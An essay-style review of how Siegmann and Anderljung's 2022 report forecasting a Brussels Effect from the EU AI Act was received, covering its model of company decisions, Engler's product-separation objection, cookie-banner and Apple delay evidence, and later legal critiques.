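# Reception and critiques of "The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence" by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung

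## What the report forecast in August 2022

The Brussels Effect is the spread of European Union rules to places where EU law does not apply. Anu Bradford of Columbia Law School introduced the term in 2012. A company may follow an EU rule in Texas because maintaining one version of a product is cheaper than maintaining two, or a foreign parliament may copy the rule into its own law. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung forecast that parts of the EU's planned AI law would change AI products and AI laws elsewhere. Siegmann was then a predoctoral fellow in economics at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and Anderljung was head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the research organisation that published the report.

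The main precedent was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel had both called for a GDPR for AI in 2019. The privacy law had already affected users outside the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a Princeton thesis which found that 58% of popular websites gave American users the right both to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere.

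### The draft AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. When the report came out, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, were still negotiating the text, and Siegmann and Anderljung worked mainly from the Commission's version.

That version sorted AI by risk. It banned subliminal or exploitative manipulation that causes harm, social scoring by public authorities, and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places. It required disclosure for chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition systems, so that people would know they were dealing with AI. Most other systems were subject only to voluntary codes.

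The heaviest duties fell on "high-risk" systems. Some were products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already covered, such as medical devices, toys and machinery. The rest were systems for listed sensitive uses, including hiring and worker management, school admissions, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, policing, border control and the courts. Producers had to show that a high-risk system met requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity before selling it in the EU. Many could do the assessment themselves. Fines ran up to 6% of global revenue or €30 million, whichever was higher.

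The Commission estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market would count as high-risk and so fall under the strictest part of the law. Siegmann and Anderljung's summary restates this as a share of the EU AI market. The Commission expected compliance to add at most 6–10% to development investment for high-risk systems, while a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17%.

### Bradford's theory and a wider definition

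Bradford (2012) argued in *The Brussels Effect* that the EU could set rules for global commerce without international institutions or other countries' cooperation. In *Exporting Standards*, a shorter version of the article, Bradford (2014) distinguishes this market mechanism from treaties, which governments negotiate, and from coercion by threats or sanctions. Foreign companies adjust reluctantly because they would otherwise have to give up European customers.

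Bradford names five conditions for the Brussels Effect. The regulator needs a large domestic market, the institutional capacity to regulate, and a preference for strict rules. Its targets must be inelastic, meaning that they cannot easily move to escape the rules. Consumers mostly stay where they are, whereas capital can move abroad. Finally, the company's production must be non-divisible, meaning that the company cannot easily follow different rules in different markets. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives the example of a global merger, which cannot go ahead in one country and not in another. A product may also be technically hard to split, or splitting it may lose too much in economies of scale.

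Bradford uses "de facto effect" to mean companies voluntarily applying EU rules abroad, and "de jure effect" to mean foreign governments adopting similar rules. In her 2014 account, the first leads to the second because exporters that already pay to comply with EU rules lobby their own governments to make domestic rivals do the same. By 2021 she was describing a broader set of routes, including countries with fewer regulatory resources using EU law as a ready-made template.

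Siegmann and Anderljung use "Brussels Effect" for any regulatory diffusion from the EU, whether or not market forces cause it. They also treat diffusion as a matter of degree. Both choices make the forecast easier to fulfil. Alex Engler, in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (June 2022), uses the term only for the EU's ability to set worldwide standards unilaterally through the appeal of its 450 million consumers. He had no doubt that the Act would affect AI systems abroad and inspire similar legislation, but he expected only a limited Brussels Effect. Some of the apparent disagreement about the forecast therefore comes from different definitions of the term.

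### The company's two decisions

The de facto half of the forecast rests on a simple model of how a multinational company responds to a new EU rule. The company first decides whether the EU market is still worth serving. If it stays, it must build a compliant product and then decide whether to sell that product elsewhere too or keep a separate version for the rest of the world, which Siegmann and Anderljung call differentiation. A de facto effect occurs only if the company stays and does not differentiate.

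The second decision turns on a comparison of profits outside the EU. The company will sell the compliant product abroad if:

*revenue abroad from the compliant version − variable cost of EU compliance abroad*

is greater than

*revenue abroad from the other version − cost of meeting other countries' rules − cost of maintaining two versions.*

The comparison leaves out the fixed cost of EU compliance, because the company has already paid it to stay in Europe. Companies are therefore more likely to extend a requirement beyond the EU if it is expensive once and cheap to repeat, such as setting up a risk management process, than if it needs extra staff for every new group of customers. The model assumes that a product that complies with EU rules also complies with rules elsewhere, so the comparison fails if another country passes incompatible ones.

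Five factors feed into the two decisions. They follow Bradford's conditions, though Siegmann and Anderljung broaden several of them.

**Market properties.** A large EU market gives companies a reason to stay, and a large EU share of their sales makes it less worthwhile to build a separate version for other markets. Estimates of the EU's share of the world AI market ranged from 15%, based on its share of world GDP, to the Commission's 22%, based on software sales. Siegmann and Anderljung settled on at least 15%. For EU rules to spread, the companies must also be multinational. EU chemicals regulation spread because the industry was globalised, but EU metals regulation did not because hardly any metals firms sold across borders. This is a difficulty for the AI Act, since many of its high-risk uses are in government or national industries.

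**Stringency.** EU rules have to be stricter than other countries' rules in at least one respect, or following them abroad would not change what a company does there. Siegmann and Anderljung expected EU rules to meet this condition relative to US rules, but were less sure about China's.

Siegmann and Anderljung count expertise, coherent rules, the power to punish, and the advantage of moving first as parts of regulatory capacity. Well-made rules cost less to follow, and buyers may come to trust products that meet them. The draft AI Act gave some reason to doubt that the EU's rules would be well made, because it required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which is close to impossible. Enforcement was also doubtful, and rules that companies can ignore inside the EU are unlikely to have much effect outside it. The Commission foresaw between 1 and 25 extra staff per member state,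 and in 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties had found that 98% of the major GDPR cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved.

The Brussels Effect requires inelastic demand, meaning demand that holds up when compliance raises prices or removes features. Siegmann and Anderljung expected this within the EU in the short run, because consumers will not emigrate to get a cheaper AI product, though developers might launch later in Europe or invest less there. Outside the EU, compliant products compete directly with non-compliant ones, so demand for them depends heavily on whether buyers see EU compliance as a mark of quality.

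Differentiation costs are high when compliance changes an early stage of development, such as training, and low when it only requires a different user interface.

### How other governments might follow

Siegmann and Anderljung describe four channels for the de jure effect. In the blueprint channel, a government copies EU rules because it expects them to serve its own aims. The EU's 1985 product liability directive spread to more than a dozen countries this way. The multilateral channel runs through international bodies and negotiations, especially standard-setting organisations, where the EU has long been influential. The de facto channel is Bradford's lobbying mechanism. In the conditionality channel, the EU offers something in return, as when Japan strengthened its privacy law and gained easier data transfers with Europe.

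Siegmann and Anderljung rated the blueprint and multilateral channels the most promising for de jure diffusion. The draft AI Act had no equivalent of the GDPR's reward for countries with matching laws, so the conditionality channel was weak. Lobbying was the core mechanism in Bradford's 2014 account, but they found only one clear EU precedent for it, an environmental auditing scheme whose rules shaped an international standard in 1996. The heads of Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft had called for an American privacy law after the GDPR, but it was hard to tell whether any serious lobbying followed. The de jure forecast therefore relies mostly on imitation and diplomacy, which count as a Brussels Effect only under the wider definition.

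Siegmann and Anderljung also cautioned that a foreign law resembling the AI Act does not prove EU influence, because two governments facing the same problem may arrive at the same answer. Showing influence requires tracing how the EU's action contributed. They expected the effect to reach mainly countries with less geopolitical weight, and China sooner than the United States.

### The forecasts by type of system

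A summary table in the report gives a separate verdict for each part of the draft Act. The de facto verdicts, reordered here from most to least likely, were these:

| Type of system or rule | De facto effect | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Products already under EU safety law (medical devices, toys, machinery) | Likely | The Act adds requirements that are actually new |
| Foundation models and other general-purpose systems | Likely for some | Size of the high-risk market, whether the Act covers these models, whether compliance affects pre-training |
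| Disclosure duties (chatbots, deepfakes) | Likely for some, strength uncertain | Customers see disclosure as a sign of quality |
| Worker management, including hiring and task allocation | Plausible | Buyers see compliance as an improvement, and the industry is not too regional |
| Remote biometric identification, legal software | Perhaps | EU requirements become the gold standard |
| Ban on manipulation | Perhaps | Recommendation algorithms might count as manipulative |
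| Credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement | Probably not | Markets are regional, or the user is a government |
| Bans on social scoring and live biometric identification | Probably not | The bans apply mainly to governments |

Medical devices are the strongest case. Manufacturers tend to design one product to satisfy both EU and US regulators, and much of the development cost goes into studies of safety and efficacy. A change that meant repeating those studies for a second version would be very expensive. Machinery is a less certain case because its buyers are often manufacturers who could build their next factory elsewhere.

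The effect on foundation models, which developers train once and adapt to many tasks, was hard to forecast because the negotiators had not decided how to treat them. In November 2021, the Council's Slovenian presidency proposed leaving general-purpose systems out of the high-risk category unless their providers intended them for high-risk uses. In May 2022, the French presidency proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to them. Even if the law imposed no duties on the provider of a large language model, a business that built a hiring tool on the model might require by contract that it comply. A provider could also refuse such customers. OpenAI's guidelines for GPT-3 already prohibited using it to help decide eligibility for credit or employment.

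Credit scoring ranked near the bottom because national rules differ and few companies assess consumers across borders. Government systems also ranked low because states often prefer local suppliers. In both cases, Siegmann and Anderljung wrote, EU requirements could still spread through global vendors if those vendors came to supply the underlying systems.

The table's forecasts about foreign laws are less definite. It lists the de jure effect of the bans and disclosure duties as unclear. For the high-risk requirements, Siegmann and Anderljung write that adoption abroad "could plausibly be the most important impact of the regulation". A country might reject the Act's structure, or draw up its own list of risky uses, and still borrow the EU's standards for what developers of risky systems should do.

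### How firm the forecast was

In the abstract, Siegmann and Anderljung "tentatively conclude" that both effects are likely "for parts of" the EU regime. The table gives its verdicts in words, without probabilities or dates, and most of them depend on a condition that nobody could check in 2022. A year later, Siegmann and Anderljung (2023) repeated the tentative wording in *The Brussels Effect and AI*, a short summary of their work, and wrote that parts of the regulation "will most likely not diffuse".

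The report's qualifiers are easily lost in citation, and its executive summary makes stronger claims than its detailed discussion. The summary lists medical devices, some worker management systems, certain legal technology and a subset of biometric systems as cases where a de facto effect is "particularly likely". In the detailed discussion, Siegmann and Anderljung are "unsure" about worker management and put forward legal and biometric systems "less confidently". The forecast for disclosure duties also varies, from "likely for some" in the table to a "very weak" effect in the text just before it. The detailed discussion is the better guide to what they believed, because they weigh the reasons on each side there.

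Siegmann and Anderljung wanted to know whether people concerned about advanced AI should work on EU policy. The case for doing so depended on whether EU rules would affect how companies develop advanced AI, whether outsiders could improve those rules, and whether the rules would spread beyond Europe. They thought the first two were likely but were unsure of the third, so they set out to study it. Even if the Brussels Effect was strong, other work might still do more good.

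Siegmann and Anderljung were roughly 75% confident that a stronger Brussels Effect would be welcome, which is a separate judgment from how likely the effect was. They thought the spread of EU rules could counter the pressure on countries and companies to compete by lowering standards. But a single regulatory model used worldwide would leave less room to experiment and be harder to correct if it proved inadequate, and it might bind American companies more than Chinese ones. They were more confident that improving the EU's rules was worthwhile, and expected this to be more useful than trying to spread them.

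## Can companies keep a separate AI product for Europe?

The forecast of a de facto Brussels Effect fails wherever a company can cheaply sell different versions of a product in Europe and elsewhere. Software companies can often do this by geo-fencing, which means offering, changing or withholding a feature based on the user's location. Alex Engler analyzed much of this problem in a June 2022 Brookings paper, two months before Siegmann and Anderljung published their report, which cites him repeatedly.

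Engler distinguished connected platforms, such as LinkedIn, from software that a vendor builds separately for each customer. Some of LinkedIn's algorithms place job advertisements and recommend candidates, which could make them high-risk under the draft Act. They learn from one worldwide network of users, so LinkedIn cannot easily separate out a European model. Changes that satisfy the EU would therefore reach users almost everywhere. Engler also expected LinkedIn and its owner, Microsoft, to resist any foreign law that conflicted with the EU's, which would add a de jure effect to the de facto one.

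A vendor of hiring software, by contrast, may build a new model for each job opening, with further versions for different regions and languages. Engler thought such a vendor would probably apply the full requirements only to the models its clients use in the EU. It might keep performance logs for every model, because the logging code is easy to reuse and the records are useful. It would have less reason to pay for human oversight, careful data cleaning or quality management where no regulator would check. Software for managing employees fell in between. A multinational client with some staff in the EU might want one compliant system for everyone, but the vendor could also charge more for European use.

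Engler expected EU rules to spread much more for AI inside regulated goods such as medical devices and machinery. A manufacturer saves money by using the same production line and tests for every market, whereas he described code as "far more flexible".

### Early and late forks

Siegmann and Anderljung concede much of this. They expected the cost of identifying EU customers to be low and mostly fixed. A company could check IP addresses, ask customers where they are, or release a product only in European app stores, and they thought a good-faith effort would probably satisfy the law. The cost would rise if regulators heavily punished companies for failing to identify EU customers.

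They also describe companies that had already separated their products. After a 2018 revision of the rules on driver assistance, Tesla used a software update to restrict Autopilot in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. In January 2021 WhatsApp announced a compulsory privacy update, and some of the most criticized terms applied only to users outside Europe.

In reply to the objection, Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish changes by how early in development they have to be made. A developer designs a system, gathers data, trains a model, often fine-tunes it on further data for a particular use, tests it, and adds an interface. If the developer can comply by changing only the interface, for instance by adding a line that tells users they are talking to a chatbot, the two versions share the same underlying system. Siegmann and Anderljung call this late forking. If the training data falls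 short of EU standards, the developer has to collect new data, train again, and then maintain two systems. This early forking duplicates work and gives up economies of scale in computing power, staff and user data.

The draft Act contained requirements of both kinds. Rules on training data and on robustness to unfamiliar conditions looked likely to force early forks, while disclosure rules did not. Other requirements were harder to classify, because a developer might meet them by fine-tuning a finished model or filtering its outputs. Siegmann and Anderljung called this "largely an empirical question". The answer matters a great deal for foundation models, which are the most expensive systems to train twice. If a filter can make such a model compliant, the cost of training gives the developer no reason to extend compliance abroad. For the same reason, Siegmann and Anderljung accepted Engler's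 LinkedIn example only to the extent that the Act required changes deep in the system.

An early fork can also work against the Brussels Effect. The draft AI Act told developers of high-risk systems to take account of the geographical setting in which a system would operate. If regulators read this as a demand for European training data, developers would have to build a separate European model. They would then have little reason to make their non-European model follow EU rules. Siegmann and Anderljung also noted that the traits of a successful employee may differ between regions, which would encourage vendors to train separate hiring models. This is close to Engler's argument.

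If the monitoring that the Act requires uncovers a fault in a company's European product, the company may feel compelled to fix its separate products elsewhere too, especially if an American court would expect it to have known about the fault. Siegmann and Anderljung offered this as speculation, and added that the same worry might instead lead a company to make its products more different, so that a fault in one would not imply a fault in the other.

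### A worked example

In an invented example, a company has already built a compliant product for Europe and must decide what to sell in the rest of the world. Complying there too would cost €3 million. Keeping a separate version would cost €0.2 million for locating users, plus the cost of the fork. For simplicity, the example assumes that complying with other countries' rules costs nothing.

| Situation | Cost of one compliant product | Cost of two versions | Cheaper choice |
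|---|---|---|---|
| Late fork costing €1m | €3m | €1.2m | Two versions |
| Early fork costing €10m | €3m | €10.2m | One product |
| Early fork costing €10m, and compliance loses €8m of sales abroad | €11m | €10.2m | Two versions |

With the early fork, the company goes back to two versions once compliance reduces its foreign sales by more than €7.2 million. The third row is consistent with the report's model, but it means an early fork can produce a de facto effect only if foreign customers are also willing to buy the compliant version.

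The cost of locating users never changes whether a company keeps a separate product for Europe. The objection is strong because creating a separate version late in development costs little. If a company had to retrain its model to create one, it would gain little from knowing exactly where its users were.

### The exchange of November 2022

Engler and Anderljung discussed these arguments in an online debate on 9 November 2022, hosted by the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung and available as *Transkript zur SNV Policy Debatte "Der Brüssel-Effekt"*. Anderljung began by saying that a carmaker that has changed its factory to meet California's emission rules may as well sell the cleaner car across the United States, because running two production lines is complicated. He thought the same might happen with AI where compliance meant retraining a model from scratch.

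Engler replied that companies selling AI hiring tools already build separate models for individual job postings, using data from one employer and allowing for local language and hiring law, so adapting some of them to EU rules adds little cost. He granted that such a company might keep its records the same way everywhere, but thought it would probably not pay for risk management and human oversight in places where "no one's holding our feet to the fire".

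Anderljung and Engler both used Uber as an example, and neither knew how it would turn out. They expected a global effect if Uber assigned rides with one algorithm across many markets, and a much weaker one if it already used different algorithms in different places.

Engler agreed with Siegmann and Anderljung that making a separate version of a medical device for Europe is expensive, but he doubted that the EU would set the rules alone. American manufacturers, whose biggest export market is the EU, had long helped to shape European standards and had recently been through a larger change in device regulation. He accepted that whether the result counted as a Brussels Effect depended on the definition.

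Anderljung wondered during the debate whether he and Engler "just disagree about how to summarize our views". On product separation, this seems mostly right. Both agreed that systems shared across borders would spread EU rules and that locally built ones would spread them less. The remaining question was how many high-risk systems were of each kind, and neither had an estimate. On hiring, Engler had the better argument because he described how vendors build the models. His account supports the report's cautious "plausible" for worker management over the "particularly likely" in its executive summary.

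### What websites did about privacy law

The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, has applied since 2018, so researchers can observe how companies behave when they can choose whether to treat Europe separately. In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) compared websites as they appeared from servers in ten countries in January 2025. Germany and Spain represented the EU, and the others were Australia, Brazil, Canada, India, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea and the United States (California). An automated browser spent 60 seconds on each site, logged its connections to advertising, analytics and social media trackers, and took a screenshot. The researchers then checked the screenshots for cookie banners.

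Yu and colleagues started with 525 globally popular sites, of which 420 loaded successfully in all ten countries. Of those, 119 (28%) showed a banner in every country, 68 showed one only in Germany and Spain, and 97 showed none anywhere. Most of the rest showed one in some other mix of countries, including 16 sites that did so only in Germany, Spain and the United States. The sites made an average of 4.8 tracker connections for visitors in EU countries and 9.7 for visitors elsewhere. Yu and colleagues see a moderate Brussels Effect in the worldwide banners, but conclude that EU law works mainly as a "Brussels shield" that protects people in the EU and does little for anyone else.

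About 310 of the 420 sites showed a banner to visitors in Germany, and roughly four in ten of those also showed it in all ten countries. Even that share probably overstates the voluntary spread of EU rules, because some sites may have been following local law. The privacy laws of all ten countries generally require some notice to users, and several require consent before tracking.

A banner is also a late fork, and a site can show the same one in Berlin and Los Angeles while loading different trackers in each city. For 36 of the popular sites, Yu and colleagues compared visits in which the user accepted tracking with visits in which the user ignored the banner. Ignoring it reduced tracker connections by 48.5% in Germany and 21.1% in the United States. Their design can show that tracking differs by location, but it cannot prove that the law causes the difference.

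The 2019 figure that Siegmann and Anderljung cite, 58% of websites offering Americans two GDPR rights, looks more favourable to their forecast, but it doesn't measure whether websites wait for consent before tracking. A company that honours erasure requests worldwide pays mainly to set up a procedure, while one that waits for consent risks losing advertising income whenever a visitor ignores the banner, much like the company in the third row of the table. The report's model would therefore predict that erasure rights spread more than consent does. The figures also come from different years and samples, and a California law passed in 2018, similar to the GDPR, gave websites another reason to offer these rights to Americans.

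Both figures concern privacy law, not the AI Act. Siegmann and Anderljung warned against relying on the comparison, because data handling comes early in production and the GDPR reaches unusually far beyond the EU. Both features should make a Brussels Effect more likely for privacy than for most AI rules. Many sites geo-fence their banners anyway, which is a bad sign for a Brussels Effect from the AI Act requirements that companies can meet by making a separate EU version late in development.

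### AI products that Europeans got late or not at all

In June 2026 Apple introduced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, and said it would not offer it on iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software release. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. Apple said regulators had rejected all its proposals for launching the assistant while safely supporting rival ones. Europeans would still get Siri AI on Mac computers and the Vision Pro headset.

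Apple has an interest in blaming the law, and ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reported that the EU blamed Apple. The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026) noted that this was the second European delay for Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. Apple (2025) had complained the previous September that the DMA made Europeans wait for features or go without them.

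Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) reported that Apple had first proposed an EU-specific solution, which by Apple's account the European Commission did not accept. Apple could have launched its original design elsewhere whether Europe got a special version or none at all. Apple also geo-fences for reasons other than EU law. TechNode's *Apple delays AI-powered Siri in EU and China over regulatory hurdles* (2026) reported that the company was holding back the same assistant in mainland China.

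This is strong evidence that a large company can treat Europe separately, but it is weaker evidence against the report. Siegmann and Anderljung suggested in 2022 that much of the DMA would not have a strong de facto effect, citing the costs of differentiation, and encouraged others to study the question.

Delays are more common than outright refusals, and harder to interpret. In July 2026, Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* covered a GovAI study that compared delays in the release of 375 large language models in the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom between June 2018 and May 2026. EU Tech Loop's *Study: data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe* reports that companies also commonly cite the DMA and the AI Act when they delay or withhold products.

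A company that launches a model late in Europe may or may not be keeping a separate product there. If it releases the same model three months later, it still has a single product, and may even have changed it for everyone in the meantime. Geo-fencing threatens the forecast only when the company releases an altered model in Europe, though slower launches do make the EU a less valuable market and so weaken its influence over design.

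### General-purpose models and chatbot notices

Engler's objection is strongest for hiring software, but it can't be tested there yet because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The logic of forking suggests that some of these duties will spread with the models. A developer that changes how it trains a model to satisfy the EU will usually want to sell that model everywhere, and one that has written documentation for European customers has little reason to keep it from others. But an extra filter on outputs is much easier to confine to Europe.

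It is still unclear whether developers apply these duties, or the voluntary code of practice that accompanies them, outside the EU. Selling the same model in Paris and Chicago would not settle the question, because a developer might have taken the same precautions without the law. In that case, their use in Chicago would not be a Brussels Effect. Siegmann and Anderljung thought in 2022 that some widely available models might already meet many of the high-risk requirements.

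Chatbot disclosure could provide a clearer test, because the 2022 forecasts differed. In the Brookings paper, Engler expected websites worldwide to show disclosure notices. Adding a notice is trivial, so he saw no reason to build a separate chatbot for European visitors. He was less confident about phone apps, which companies often already tailor to each country.

Siegmann and Anderljung agreed that the notice would cost little, but pointed out that showing it only to Europeans would cost no more. A chatbot that identifies itself as a machine might also serve customers less well. They expected disclosure to spread beyond Europe only if customers came to see it as a sign of honesty, or punished companies that disclosed only to Europeans. They looked for evidence from a similar 2018 Californian law but found no published evaluation of its effects outside California.

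The mixed record of cookie banners, which are also cheap to add and to restrict by region, fits their caution better than Engler's confidence. The AI Act's disclosure duties took effect only on 2 August 2026, according to *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable watermarks. It is still unclear whether companies now show chatbot notices outside Europe. Researchers could find out by opening the same chatbots from several countries, as Yu and colleagues did with websites.

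## How the report was used in the AI Act debate and by legal scholars

When Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast, EU policymakers were already presenting global influence as a reason to pass the AI Act. At Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's debate in November 2022, Anderljung said he and Siegmann had wanted to test this claim because they could find no sustained study of it. Engler thought policymakers sometimes used the claim to justify moving quickly. The Council hoped to settle its position on the Act within weeks, and the Parliament looked likely to vote on its own in early 2023, so the text could still change.

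### Advice to lawmakers in November 2022

Engler and Anderljung both told lawmakers not to rush. Engler said that the Act would matter a great deal to Europeans even if nobody else copied it, and that too much of it was still unclear, including its definition of AI and how national authorities would enforce it. Anderljung argued that rushing could be a mistake even for a government that badly wanted a Brussels Effect. He said that no other jurisdiction was about to produce equally comprehensive rules, and he was sure that the United States would not on the EU's timescale. The report lists the EU's head start among the reasons other governments might copy it, but the EU could take longer and still be first.

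Anderljung and Engler were also both concerned about technical standards. Anderljung expected much of the Act's effect to depend on how standards bodies interpreted single words, such as "representative" for training data or "accurate" for a model. He wanted those bodies to include a wide range of expertise and interests. Engler went further and said that bodies dominated by private companies should not write the standards for AI in hiring, education or finance. He suggested that a central EU board or a group of national regulators write them instead.

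Anderljung also had advice for Britain and Canada, which both wanted to regulate AI slightly differently from the EU. He thought they could safely choose their own list of risky systems, but should keep their requirements for those systems consistent with the EU's. Otherwise companies would have to build separate products for each market.

The two men disagreed about general-purpose AI. The Council was proposing to regulate the models themselves as well as their high-risk uses. Engler called the proposal "deeply confused". He said it had no workable definition of general-purpose AI and abandoned the Act's principle of regulating according to risk. He argued that people would use the models in too many ways for one set of standards to make the high-risk uses safer, and that the text did nothing about harms such as deepfakes and hate speech.

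Anderljung thought the Council was moving in the right direction, though he disagreed with parts of its text. He expected foundation models to need their own regulation eventually, because so many products would depend on them. Poor cybersecurity in one model, for example, could harm everyone who built on it. He accepted that "general purpose" was probably the wrong category to regulate, and said a model's place in the supply chain mattered more. Engler wanted the company that used a model for a high-risk purpose to bear most of the legal responsibility, and to get the information it needed from the developer. Anderljung agreed that developers should share this information, and thought parts of the Council's text would help. He also wanted them to help prevent anyone from using their models for high-risk purposes without the authorities knowing.

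The final Act has elements of both positions. Crum (2025) explains in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and publish technical information. Providers of the most capable models, currently identified by a threshold of 10^25 computing operations, must also test them, reduce the risks they find and track serious incidents. The documentation duty is close to what Engler asked for, but the testing duty regulates the model itself, which he had opposed. Crum attributes the new category to the release of ChatGPT in late November 2022, but the Council was already working on such rules when Engler and Anderljung met three weeks earlier. Nothing in the debate shows that either man influenced the outcome.

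### The June 2023 summary

In June 2023 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published Siegmann and Anderljung's short summary of their report. They changed little, but noted that recent amendments to the Act had added requirements for foundation models. Their 2022 forecast for these models had depended partly on whether the Act would cover them, so that condition was now closer to being met. They did not say whether this made them more confident in the forecast.

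Siegmann and Anderljung's list of cases where a de facto effect was "particularly likely" still included some worker management systems, seven months after Engler had explained why hiring software was easy to separate by region. They left out the original report's comparison with a "Washington Effect" and a "Beijing Effect", both of which they had rated less likely than a Brussels Effect. They also raised a new possibility that if companies extend EU rules to their products worldwide, AI companies' voluntary standards might spread as well, which would make those standards more important.

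### What later writers cited it for

It is unclear whether any Commission, Council or Parliament paper cited the report during the negotiations. The Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, and the Council followed in May. Commentators still disagreed then about the Act's likely influence. *The Dawn of Regulated AI* (2024), an article in a European law journal, called the Act a likely reference point for many other legislators. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI Act could have global impact* (2024) treated a Brussels Effect for AI as an open question.

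That August, the Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024) predicted that large American companies would stay in the EU and generally comply with the Act even in the United States. The report made a similar forecast for large US technology companies, but the Center could have reached its prediction independently by applying Bradford's theory to the same law.

Almada's *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective* (2025) cites the report for the history of EU product safety law, which has inspired regulation in other countries. AI World's weekly newsletter, *Notable AI Research Papers* (2026), uses it to explain the difference between de facto and de jure effects. Crum cites it as an early contribution to the debate over whether the Act would have a Brussels Effect. These citations suggest that the report became a standard reference on the subject, but they are not evidence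 that its forecast came true.

### Greenleaf's four effects

Writers who agree about what will happen can still disagree about whether to call it a Brussels Effect. In *EU AI Act*, Greenleaf complains that people use the term loosely, and he distinguishes four meanings. The table compares these meanings with the report's categories.

| Greenleaf's effect | Treatment by Siegmann and Anderljung | Bradford's market mechanism? |
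|---|---|---|
| EU law binds companies abroad because their actions have effects in the EU | A form of pressure on foreign governments to adopt similar rules | No |
| Foreign legislatures copy EU law | De jure effect, mainly through the blueprint channel | Only where exporters lobby for it |
| Companies voluntarily apply EU rules to their operations worldwide | De facto effect | Yes |
| International agreements and technical standards include EU rules | De jure effect, through the multilateral channel | No |

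The two schemes differ most in the first row. The Act covers a company in Texas if people in the EU use the output of its AI system. Greenleaf already counts this extension of EU law as a Brussels Effect. Siegmann and Anderljung reserve "de facto effect" for companies that follow EU rules where no law requires them to, so the Texan company would count only if it also applied the rules to its American customers. They noted the Act's reach in 2022, citing an earlier article by Greenleaf, but did not think it was strong enough to push many governments into copying the law.

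Greenleaf's distinctions also help interpret newer evidence. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports research finding that nearly half of the companies that mention the Act in their governance disclosures have no legal duty to follow it. These companies are candidates for voluntary adoption, while the others may just be obeying the law. The finding supports the view that the Act influences companies beyond its legal reach. It is weaker evidence about products, since a company can mention the Act in a disclosure without changing what it sells. The research also covers only companies that mention the Act, so it cannot show how common such influence is among companies in general.

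If a government adopts parts of the Act after EU diplomats recommend them, Siegmann and Anderljung would count this as a Brussels Effect, but Engler, who defines the term more narrowly, would not. Evidence could not settle this disagreement because it is about definitions. Whether the government adopted those parts because of the EU is a question of fact, and the answer doesn't depend on which definition is used.

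### Could the Act spread weak protection?

Almada and Radu raised a different kind of objection in 2024. As Crum summarises it, they argue that the Act relies on product safety law, which is too limited a tool for its stated aim of protecting fundamental rights. Other countries that follow the EU would therefore copy a law that fails to achieve that aim. Almada and Radu call this a "Brussels side effect". They expect the Act to spread at least in part, and cite Siegmann and Anderljung several times in explaining why.

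Their argument starts from the fact that the EU can legislate only where its member states have authorised it to, and that protecting fundamental rights is not a sufficient basis for a law on its own. The Act therefore rests mainly on the EU's power to harmonise rules in its single market, and its drafters adapted the existing system for regulating goods such as toys and machinery. In that system, risk means the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. This formula works better for a machine that might injure its operator than for many small intrusions that add up to a serious loss of privacy, or for damage to democracy that nobody can measure.

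The Act also leaves much of the detail to technical standards written by private bodies, and most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. If this approach spreads, the public may take a certificate of conformity as proof that a product respects people's rights. Developers may then pay less attention to harms that the standards leave out. Countries with little technical expertise may be especially likely to copy the Act along with its weaknesses.

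Siegmann and Anderljung could accept most of this. They mainly advised EU lawmakers to take great care over the Act because its flaws might spread with it, and Almada and Radu describe one such flaw. But the objection challenges the report's model of company behaviour, which assumes that a product that complies with EU rules complies with everyone else's. A country that protects rights more directly might require more of companies than the EU does.

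The harm from this side effect would depend on what other countries add to the rules they copy. Most do not share the EU's limits on legislation, so they could borrow its technical requirements and add stronger rights. In the November 2022 debate, an audience member raised the related fear that authoritarian governments would misuse European rules as a model. Engler replied that such governments had been inventive enough without European help. Anderljung suggested that the influence could also be good, because a European law that let the police do their work while protecting civil liberties might win over governments undecided between the two.

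### Ambiguity and over-regulation

The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo doubts that the Act will have much influence abroad. According to Crum, Pagallo cites the many ambiguities in the Act's text and the likelihood that AI will develop faster than the law.

Siegmann and Anderljung anticipated both points. They expected badly written rules to spread less and urged the EU to make the Act adaptable. Anderljung also conceded in the 2022 debate that the Commission's failure to address foundation models in its first draft was a sign the EU was regulating quite early.

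Even if other governments respond to the Act's ambiguities by writing different laws, the forecast may still hold if a single product can satisfy them all. Suppose three countries regulate different lists of AI systems but all require similar testing and documentation. A company could still sell one product in all three, and the EU might have inspired the shared requirements. If one country instead requires something that another forbids, the company needs separate products and the de facto effect disappears.

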